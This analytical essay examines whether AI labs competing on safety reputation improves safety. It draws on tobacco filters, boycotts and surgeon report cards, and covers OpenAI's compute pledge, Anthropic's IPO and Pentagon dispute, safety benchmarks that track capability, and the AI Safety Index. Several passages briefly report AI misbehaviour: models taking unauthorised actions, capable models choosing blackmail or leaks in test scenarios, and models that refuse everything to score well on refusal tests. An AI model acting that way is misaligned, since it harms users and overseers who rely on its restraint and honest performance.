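Cigarette makers competed in this way in the 1950s. Studies published in 1950 linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1953 researchers reported producing tumours in mice by painting cigarette tar on their skin. Smokers wanted a safer cigarette, and the manufacturers offered them filters. Filter brands grew from less than 1% of US sales in 1950 to about half by the end of the decade. Lorillard launched its Kent brand in 1952 and advertised the filter, which contained asbestos until 1956, as the greatest health protection in cigarette history.

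Smokers could not measure tar themselves. Some manufacturers put stronger tobacco in their filter cigarettes to preserve the taste, and witnesses told a congressional hearing in 1957 that some filter brands delivered as much tar as unfiltered ones.

In 1955 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in the United States, issued guidelines telling manufacturers to stop making health claims, and to stop making claims about tar and nicotine that they couldn't prove. But in 1957 magazines began publishing test results for named brands, and manufacturers started to compete on the figures in the "tar derby". Laboratories used different methods, so advertisements contradicted one another. In 1960 the FTC persuaded the manufacturers to drop all tar claims.

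The FTC changed its mind in 1966 and allowed manufacturers to advertise figures from a standard test, in which a machine took a two-second puff once a minute. Manufacturers then designed cigarettes that scored well on the test. "Light" cigarettes had tiny holes in the filter that diluted the smoke with air. Smokers often covered the holes with their fingers or lips, and could also take bigger puffs or smoke more cigarettes.

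Researchers call this compensation, and the evidence for it is strong. In 1983 Neal Benowitz and colleagues measured cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, in the blood of 272 smokers. The levels were almost unrelated to the nicotine ratings of the smokers' brands. In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute reviewed the evidence and found that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had not benefited public health. It added that advertisements for low-tar brands may have discouraged some smokers from quitting. The FTC withdrew its support for the test in 2008, and since 2010 federal law has barred manufacturers from describing cigarettes as "light", "low" or "mild".

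The economist John Calfee, who had worked at the FTC, drew the opposite lesson from the 1950s. In a 1986 article, *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past*, he argued that competition over health claims informed smokers and hurt the industry. A manufacturer that advertised a safer brand took sales from its rivals, but it also reminded smokers that cigarettes were dangerous. US cigarette sales fell in 1953 and 1954, when such advertisements were common, and recovered after the FTC's guidelines pushed advertisers back to taste and pleasure. In his view, the FTC had rescued the manufacturers from a competition that none of them could quit alone without losing sales to the others. Calfee also credited the tar derby with cutting average tar and nicotine by about 40% in a few years.

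The fall in sales is weak evidence for this, because smokers were also reading about the cancer studies in those years. The 40% cut was measured by machine, so compensation would have reduced its benefit. But a 2004 study by Jeffrey Harris and colleagues, which followed about 940,000 Americans for six years, gives Calfee some support. Men who smoked unfiltered, high-tar cigarettes were 44% more likely to die of lung cancer than men who smoked medium-tar filter cigarettes. The researchers found no difference in risk between medium-tar, low-tar and very low-tar brands.

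The early competition may therefore have done some good, while the later "light" brands did none. Competition among AI labs over safety claims could likewise help while the claims track real danger, and stop helping once labs learn to do well on safety measures without reducing the danger. Calfee's main point may also apply, since a lab that advertises its caution tells people that AI is dangerous. But such a warning can also advertise how powerful the lab's models are.

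### Publicity after a boycott

Tobacco companies were responding to a threat to their whole industry. In *Keeping Up Appearances* (2013), the organisational researchers Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Brayden King asked how individual companies respond when activists target them. They studied 221 boycotts that attracted media attention between 1990 and 2005, and counted the targeted companies' prosocial claims, meaning public statements about their good works and values.

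Companies made significantly more of these claims after a boycott began. The increase was larger when the boycott received more media coverage, when the company had a better reputation, and when it had already made many such claims. McDonnell and King interpreted the claims as an attempt to dilute the bad news with good news.

The study measured what companies said, so it can't show whether they also behaved better. A company that improves its conduct has good reason to publicise it. But the pattern suggests that the labs with the strongest reputations for responsibility will respond to criticism with the most publicity, whether or not they change anything else.

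### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on keeping AI systems much smarter than humans under control. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike were to lead it.

Both men resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it. Leike, who soon joined Anthropic, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never come close to providing the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more compute. Some of them said the company had never made clear how it would calculate the share.

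That July, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing power to safety efforts across the whole company. This differed from the earlier promise because "safety efforts" can include product work the company would need to do anyway, such as stopping a chatbot from giving abusive answers, while the original team was to study a problem that no customer had yet.

Even the original promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If a lab's computing power doubles every year and it sets aside a fifth of its initial capacity for safety for four years, the safety team gets only about 5% of the total over that period.

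In terms of the signalling example, the promise was easy to make, and most of the large expense of keeping it lay in later years. OpenAI could enjoy the good publicity and recruit researchers in 2023, but a careless lab could have made the same announcement just as easily. The promise would have been a better signal if OpenAI had published how much computing power the team received each quarter, so that outsiders could have noticed a shortfall before the team's leaders resigned.

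### What Anthropic's reputation has bought

Anthropic has tied its name to safety more closely than any other frontier lab. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Several former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough, though some said personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei also played a part.

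The clearest benefit has been in hiring. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, and many came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks AI among the world's most neglected risks. These people had particular skills, and an ordinary software company would have found it hard to recruit them.

Safety-minded investors also provided early money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent donor to effective altruist causes, led a round of $580 million in 2022. The two rounds make up only about half a percent of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by October 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). But they came before the company had a product to sell, when other investors would have been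 hardest to find.

It is much less clear that the reputation wins business customers. Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed the lead largely to Anthropic's early focus on selling to businesses. Companies may also trust a careful lab with their data, but the Ramp figures can't show how much of the lead comes from that trust rather than from the quality of Anthropic's coding tools or the size of its sales force.

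Later events suggest that capability mattered a great deal. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in three months to reach $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing for a company growing so fast. He thought Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI because customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, a reputation for safety did not protect Anthropic when a rival had a better product. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's models also took unauthorised actions that summer, which may have hurt that reputation.

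### The 2026 share offering

In November 2026, Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each. Anthropic sold about 956 million of them (Anthropic, 2026), raising about $79.4 billion before fees. The full offering was the largest on record, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

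Anthropic emphasized safety to investors. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies must file before first selling shares to the public, describes a legal structure "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the long-term benefit of humanity and the interests of people its conduct affects. A group of trustees with no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters.

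Such a structure could be a costly signal, because a lab that cared only about profit would lose more by giving up control of its board than a lab that meant to put safety first anyway. But the structure is a weaker constraint than it first appears. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees, and he thinks the trustees look better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety.

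Anthropic also warned in the filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages dealt with risks. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the length of the list is weak evidence of how careful a company is.

Mowshowitz read the filing as an attempt to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He thought Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, the company expected most investors to regard caution as a cost. He also took the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did, though within five weeks the company announced its own six-week training delay.

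Much of the money Anthropic received from its offering will go towards scaling. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about ten times what the offering raised. He describes its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic warns in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. To the extent that a reputation for responsibility helped sell the shares, it helped fund faster development. That would count as backfire only if the money would otherwise have gone to slower or safer work, rather than to another lab with similar plans.

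Campaigners tried to weaken Anthropic's reputation for responsibility just before its share sale. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) said the nonprofit had signed the "MisAnthropic Statement" along with scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders. The statement accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. On the day trading began, more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters. The offering still broke the record, so the campaign had no obvious effect on the amount raised, but investors had probably made most of their decisions by then.

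### The Pentagon dispute

Refusing a customer is stronger evidence of a lab's responsibility than publishing a policy. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to agree that the US military could use its models for any lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that the government considers a danger to national security.

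A federal district court ruled in August that the government's response was retaliation and violated Anthropic's right to free speech. But in September a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

The lost contract was worth just over 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter alone. The designation could cost far more. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the dispute might do "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company also warned of disruption to its business.

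According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, the filing also listed risks from the company's political positions: possible investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for staff. Anthropic said it expected to keep speaking out anyway. These are warnings of what might happen, and Anthropic had a legal reason to be thorough, so they don't measure what the company has actually lost.

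OpenAI took over the classified work, but many consumers deleted ChatGPT and downloaded Claude. Anthropic overtook OpenAI among business customers about two months later, though the timing alone doesn't show that the dispute was the cause. Axios gave a simpler explanation, that Anthropic had long focused on businesses. Downloads are also a poor guide to revenue, since free users pay nothing and cost a lab money to serve.

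Anthropic's refusal is better evidence of its values than OpenAI's promise of computing power is of OpenAI's, because the refusal harmed Anthropic immediately and the government made that harm public. A lab with no objection to autonomous weapons would have had little reason to accept the harm unless it expected to gain more from sympathetic customers. The surge in downloads makes that motive possible in hindsight, but a lab could hardly have counted on such a surge.

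Even so, customers could learn little from the refusal about how carefully Anthropic trains its models. A lab can hold firm on surveillance and still develop new models too fast. Customers who switched to Claude because of the dispute gave Anthropic more money and influence without asking it to slow down.

### What business customers will pay for

Businesses may reward a lab for a safer model because they get the blame when their chatbots misbehave. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one lab that sells a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies. If an agency's chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers. The agency can do extra safety training itself or pay the lab more for a model that is already safer.

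In the model, a lab does an amount *n* of safety training, and an agency gets a benefit of *n*^ρ from it. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because general training transfers imperfectly to the agency's own work. The agency adds its own training until further training would cost more than the accidents it would prevent. If it wants a total of *K*, it adds *K* − *n*^ρ, or nothing if the lab's training already provides that much.

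Suppose *K* is 10 and ρ is 0.5. If the lab does 16 units of safety training, each agency gets a benefit of 4 and adds 6 itself. If the lab does 64 units, each agency gets 8 and adds 2. The chatbots are equally safe either way. The lab's additional work saves its customers money, but the chatbots become safer only once the lab does more than 100 units.

The lab also tends to do less than would be best for the industry, because it has to share the gains. With a subscription fee and the same ρ, a lab that captures half the benefit of its safety training does a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's total profit. In the example, it would do 16 units instead of the optimal 64, and the agencies would make up the difference at greater expense.

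Competition between the agencies has the opposite effect, because each one hopes to win business from the others by having fewer accidents. Tsoy found that they generally do more safety training than would maximise their joint profits. The excess is about 41% when there are four agencies, their services are moderately similar, and doubling training halves accident costs. But adding more competitors can reduce total training, since each agency then earns less and has less reason to invest.

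Pressure can help here without a label or any judgment about whether the lab is a responsible company. If journalists and courts make accidents more expensive, agencies want safer chatbots. In the same example, they would double their safety training if the penalty quadrupled.

However, customers pay to prevent the accidents that would hurt them. Tsoy deliberately left out catastrophic risks, and a travel agency has little reason to pay extra for protection against a disaster that would hit its competitors equally hard. Customers could therefore have a strong demand for reliable chatbots and almost no demand for slower development. In the model, the lab is also immune from damage to its own reputation, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's warnings to its investors.

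### When the reward is speed

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies rewards that make a careful developer faster. Han later co-wrote the experiment in which players copied their opponents' choices between safe and unsafe development.

In the 2020 model, teams race in pairs to reach a breakthrough worth a large prize. A safe team moves at speed 1 and pays a small extra cost. An unsafe team moves faster, here at 1.5, but if it wins or ties, it may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Over time, teams tend to imitate those that are doing better.

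The outcome depends on the chance of disaster. Above 78%, teams learn to be safe without help. Below 33%, everyone does better by taking the risk. In between, everyone would be better off if all teams were safe, but unsafe teams win often enough that others copy them.

The researchers then let safe teams reward each other. A rewarding team gives up some of its own speed to make a safe partner faster, for example by sharing staff or knowledge. Suppose it gives up 1.5 to add 3 to its partner's speed. Two such teams each move at 1 + 3 − 1.5, or 2.5, which is faster than an unsafe team. Rewarding teams now have the advantage over unsafe ones when the chance of disaster is above 44%.

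The help achieves nothing unless it adds more speed than it takes away. Teams that accept help without giving any also do better than generous teams, so generous teams remain rare, but their presence still encourages other teams to be safe.

Punishing unsafe teams by slowing them down usually reduced unsafe behaviour more than rewards did. It could work even when it slowed the punisher as much as the target. But when disaster was unlikely, effective punishment also discouraged risks that would have left everyone better off. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishment when the danger is clearly high.

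In this model a safe team can't cause a disaster however fast it goes, so making it faster does no harm. That no longer holds if a lab can't speed up safety research by spending more, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where even a well-meaning leader becomes dangerous once its capabilities exceed what researchers know how to handle. A reward that takes a careful lab from speed 1 to speed 2.5 could then be worse than no reward. Teams in the first model can also see whether their partners acted safely in the previous round, but customers who mistake a careless lab for a careful one would speed up the careless one.

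### The race to the top

Anthropic defends its strategy by arguing that a reputation for safety can improve safety across the industry. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to show that a lab could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". If careful labs win customers and recruits, the argument goes, their rivals will have to become more careful too. Each lab will then look for new ways to distinguish itself, and standards will rise.

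There is some evidence that labs copy one another. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI published its own that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had also asked labs for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so competition wasn't the only reason to write them.

Copying a document is also much easier than doing the work behind it. For competition to keep raising standards, leading labs need to move on to practices that careless rivals can't easily match, such as giving outside evaluators access to unreleased models. Customers then have to notice the difference and care about it. Tsoy's model gives a reason to expect this for everyday reliability, where failures hurt the customers themselves, but not for catastrophic risks.

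In the Pentagon dispute, a powerful customer wanted less restraint. Anthropic refused, but the Pentagon still didn't accept stricter terms from Anthropic, and a rival was willing to take the work. The consumer response gave OpenAI a reason to be more careful next time, which is the effect supporters of the strategy hope for. However, the government's response gave every lab a reason to be more accommodating.

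Anthropic has lost support among people who work on AI safety. Steven Adler told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and that many researchers he knew thought it more likely than any other company to cause human extinction. These researchers understand the work far better than most customers, so their approval is harder to win with publicity. They also come from the community that supplied most of Anthropic's early staff. If they stop wanting to work there, Anthropic will lose the clearest benefit of its reputation, though with more than 5,000 employees it depends on them less than it once did.

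## Safety scores that improve as models get stronger

Critics who can't inspect a lab's work often ask for a number instead, such as a score on a safety test or a grade from outside experts. These numbers let critics compare labs and notice when one gets worse. But labs can raise some safety scores simply by training a more capable model, and many critics want them to do that more slowly.

### Effort moves to what outsiders measure

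When one task is rewarded, people tend to put more effort into it and less into unrewarded ones, which economists call the multitask problem. For example, if a school pays teachers by test results, they have a reason to neglect their pupils' curiosity and clear speaking, which the tests don't measure. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses this problem to explain why an employer might pay fixed wages even when it can measure output well and its workers respond strongly to incentives.

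Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers. Some work on a task that outsiders rate, such as stopping a chatbot from giving harmful answers, and the rest work on one that nobody rates, such as looking for hidden goals in a model. The benefit of each task is the square root of the number of people doing it, so each extra person helps less. Without ratings, the lab would value both tasks equally, but good ratings bring in customers, which makes the rated task worth two or three times as much to the lab.

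| Value of the rated task to the lab | Staff on rated task | Staff on unrated task | Benefit of rated task | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as unrated task | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Twice as much | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| Three times as much | 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |

In the last row, outsiders see the rated work improve by a third, while the total benefit falls by about a tenth. Pressure could still help if it led the lab to hire more safety researchers. With 125 of them, nine-tenths on the rated task, the total benefit would return to 14.1.

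The harm also occurs only if the lab was already doing some unrated safety work. If nobody at the lab was looking for hidden goals, it has no one to move from that work to rated work, so a rating can only add to its safety work.

### Which safety tests tracked capability in 2024

A lab may not need to move any staff to raise its safety score if the score rises with the size of its models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how often this happens with benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Their paper, *Safetywashing*, shares its title with the earlier forum post.

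To measure general capability, they first collected models' results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They rescaled the results so that no benchmark counted for more because of its units, then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. Each model's capability score was its result on that combination. The score accounted for about 71% of the variation in benchmark results among 26 chat models.

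Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the researchers treated anything below 40% as low.

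| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts, a task from research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
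| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to get round a model's rules | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids ethical violations in text adventure games | −53.0% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study closely tracked capability. If critics demand a higher score on TruthfulQA, a lab can usually meet the demand by spending more on training, because scores on that benchmark had an 83.1% correlation with the computing power used. Larger models do worse on the weapons benchmark, so if critics demand a better score on it, the lab has to remove the dangerous knowledge or keep the model from using it.

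A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users. But the improvement would probably have come without the critics, and the lab can present it as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues give the example of Google DeepMind, which reported results on a set of social bias questions as a safety measure. Scores on those questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, and the questions' creators had included them only for comparison with a harder set.

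Ren and colleagues also wrote that companies do this most when they face strong public pressure or scrutiny from regulators. That is plausible, but correlations between benchmarks can't test it. They also don't show that any lab trained a larger model to improve a safety score. Labs already have much stronger reasons to scale up, so the more likely harm is that a rising score reassures people who would otherwise have asked for more.

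### Newer models and AI agents

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used 48 of the benchmarks in their main analysis. Benchmarks of ethics and bias agreed more closely with capability benchmarks than with one another. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

One example is accuracy on BBQ, which is often the only bias result that companies publish when they release a model. A typical question describes a woman and a man who often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks.

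They also found that benchmarks with similar labels often ranked models differently. Scores on two bias benchmarks, or on two benchmarks of refusing harmful requests, could have a correlation near or below zero. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Ren and colleagues' data. Among nine benchmarks that didn't track capability, many had little correlation with one another, though three jailbreak benchmarks clearly agreed.

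Desai and colleagues caution that such disagreement may mean safety has several aspects, rather than that the benchmarks are bad. Either way, a lab that chooses which results to publish has a good chance of finding a flattering one.

Benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, have other weaknesses. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four of them. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A program that always answered "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record and be right 52.7% of the time, for a score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, even though they could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

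Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails looks safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models, but it came second to last on a test of graduate-level science. It was also the worst of the 18 at recognising safe records in R-Judge. A customer who compared models using only AgentHarm could reach the opposite conclusion from one who used only R-Judge.

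Scaling may even make some agent safety scores worse. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports early signs in several benchmarks that more capable agents misbehave more or are easier to attack. The evidence is mixed. Among the first 21 models that Wang and colleagues compared, the more capable ones were more likely to choose blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety), but the correlation shrank to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the comparison to 40 models.

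### The AI Safety Index

Experts can consider evidence that a benchmark misses, such as whether a company protects whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wants the grades to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

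Seven experts gave the grades, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the campaigner Sneha Revanur. They used public documents and companies' answers to a survey, with a cut-off of 3 June 2026. Each expert decided how much weight to give the evidence, and the Institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 | Information sharing, July 2026 |
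|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | B− |
| Meta | D | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F | D |
| xAI | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | D− |

Meta is the best candidate for a lab that improved after a poor grade. It failed in the first edition, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety* (2024). It has since published a safety framework and begun paying outsiders who report flaws linked to catastrophic risks. But Meta had promised a framework at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, before it was graded. Legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union were also approaching when it published a fuller version.

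By July 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to have published its full whistleblowing policy, but journalists deserve most of the credit. According to the Index, OpenAI published it only after the media revealed how severely the policy restricted criticism of the company.

The grades also did not prevent companies from weakening their safety commitments. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to certain dangers. The graders criticised all four, but only OpenAI's overall grade fell. Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept theirs, and Meta's rose. An overall grade can hide a major retreat like this when a company does better on other indicators.

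It is hard to tell whether a high rank benefits a lab. Anthropic came top in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and it attracted many customers and investors in those years. But the graders reward many of the practices that had already given Anthropic its reputation, so the rank may have added little. News coverage of the 2026 edition didn't always flatter Anthropic either. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) led with every lab's poor marks, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the broken pledges.

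As eWeek points out, the grades don't certify how safely any particular model behaves in use. None of the six domains measures how fast a company develops new models, so a lab could accelerate and still improve its grade by publishing more. The Institute's website lists ways for companies to raise future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of its suggestions are easy, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, but others are much harder, such as its advice that Anthropic restore its promise to pause.

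The Index also has some of the same problems as the benchmarks it uses. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed strong results on safety benchmarks among the reasons for Anthropic's top grade, and in 2026 it advised Mistral to improve its weak results. Mistral could follow that advice partly by training a more capable model, if those benchmarks track capability.

### Report cards for heart surgeons

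Doctors have faced public grades for much longer than AI labs. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for each surgeon. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could see signs of risk that the adjustment missed. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

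Turning away sick patients can make a surgeon's record look better while more patients die. Suppose that 2 of every 100 healthy patients die after surgery, and that 10 of every 100 sick patients die with surgery and 20 without it. A surgeon who operates on 100 of each has 12 deaths, a rate of 6%. If the surgeon turns away half of the sick patients, the death rate among those who have surgery falls to 4.7%, but total deaths rise to 17 because 10 of the 50 patients turned away die.

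Dranove, Kessler and colleagues looked for this effect in *Is More Information Better?* (2003), using the records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states, so that national trends in heart treatment wouldn't distort the result. They also studied everyone who entered hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons can turn down bypass patients but hospitals have little control over who arrives with a heart attack.

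The researchers used hospital spending on patients in the previous year to measure how ill they had been beforehand. Between 1990 and 1994, this spending fell by 7% among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania but hardly changed in the other states. Among heart attack patients, it rose by 8% in the two states and 9% elsewhere. Surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania had therefore shifted towards healthier patients, even though heart attack patients there were no healthier.

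Healthier heart attack patients had more bypass operations and slightly fewer later admissions for heart failure. Among patients who had already been in hospital the year before, the rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks also increased. The evidence that deaths rose among these sicker patients was weaker. The increase was statistically significant assuming the report cards took effect in New York in 1993, but not assuming they took effect in 1991. Hospital spending rose for both groups.

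The death rate among bypass patients fell by about one percentage point, which, taken alone, would suggest that the report cards worked. Earlier studies of New York had found a similar fall and credited better care. Dranove and colleagues attributed the fall to the selection of healthier patients for surgery.

The report cards also did some good. Sicker patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better at treating them. Dranove and colleagues warned that they had measured only the first few years, and that surgeons might improve their skills over a longer period.

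Later research supports that possibility. Healthcare Economist's *Do Surgeons Strategically Select Patients to Improve Scores* (2012) reports that Chen and Meinecke found both better care and patient selection when states published the results. In a 2013 study of Pennsylvania, Jonathan Kolstad found that surgeons responded to learning how they compared with their colleagues, even when the information did not affect patient demand. This response was four times as large as their response to profit incentives. Safety grades might likewise influence researchers and executives who care about doing safety work well, even if customers ignore the grades.

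### What has made scores harder to game

California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness rather than by operation, so a hospital couldn't improve its figures just by refusing to operate on sick patients. Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that these report cards shifted surgery towards healthier patients, and heart failure among heart attack patients fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to states without report cards. But the two states used less detailed medical records, and the researchers had expected their report cards to have little effect on behaviour, so surgeons may have paid less attention to them.

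Changing the formula for an AI safety score can separate safety from capability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of calibration is the Brier score, where lower is better. It adds the squared gap between confidence and accuracy to a second term, which shrinks as a model becomes very accurate. Root mean squared (RMS) calibration error, where lower is also better, uses only the gap.

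| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker but honest about its limits | 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0 |
| Stronger but badly calibrated | 95% | 85% | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The stronger model gets a much better Brier score even though its confidence is less reliable. When Ren and colleagues compared real chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while RMS calibration error had only a 20.1% correlation. A lab that wants to do well on RMS calibration error has to work on calibration itself.

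Scaling has also helped less against attacks designed to break a model's defences than on fixed sets of difficult questions. Scores on ANLI, a set of language questions that researchers chose because they fooled the models of the time, had an 81.5% correlation with capability. The correlation was −28.4% for scores against an automated method that searches for text to break a model's safeguards. Ren and colleagues found the same contrast in image models.

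A model can score well on some tests by giving the same answer every time, and a second test can reveal this. For example, a model that refuses every request will do well on a test of refusing harmful ones, so researchers built over-refusal tests, which penalise models for refusing harmless requests. Desai and colleagues found that models that scored high on one kind of test tended to score low on the other. A lab that reports both scores can't do well on them just by making its model more cautious.

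Fixing one weakness in a safety score can leave another in place. In R-Judge, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, cuts the score of a program that always answers "unsafe" to 0.5, no better than guessing. But balanced accuracy correlated strongly (0.71) with MMLU, a general knowledge test. Counting only the safe records that a model recognises almost removes this correlation, but gives a perfect score to a program that always answers "safe". Wang and colleagues recommend publishing the full breakdown of right and wrong answers instead of relying on one number.

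Researchers may stop using a good measure. Early researchers who tested whether image models could cope with distorted pictures used scores that adjusted for general capability, but later researchers drifted towards scores that rose with it. Ren and colleagues therefore put little trust in rules about how people should use a benchmark, and recommend designing the benchmark itself to separate safety from capability.

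## Warnings that advertise a model's power

Critics ask labs to disclose the dangers they find in new models. But a lab can rarely describe a danger without describing an ability, and customers, investors, rivals and governments hear these disclosures along with the public.

A lab can't warn only the public about a dangerous model, because the same skill makes the model both dangerous and valuable. Suppose a lab announces that its new model can break into most companies' computer networks. The public hears about a risk, but banks hear that the lab has the best tool for finding holes in their own defences, and investors hear that banks will pay for it. Rival labs learn that such a model is possible and how far behind they are. Defence ministries hear about a weapon they want to have first.

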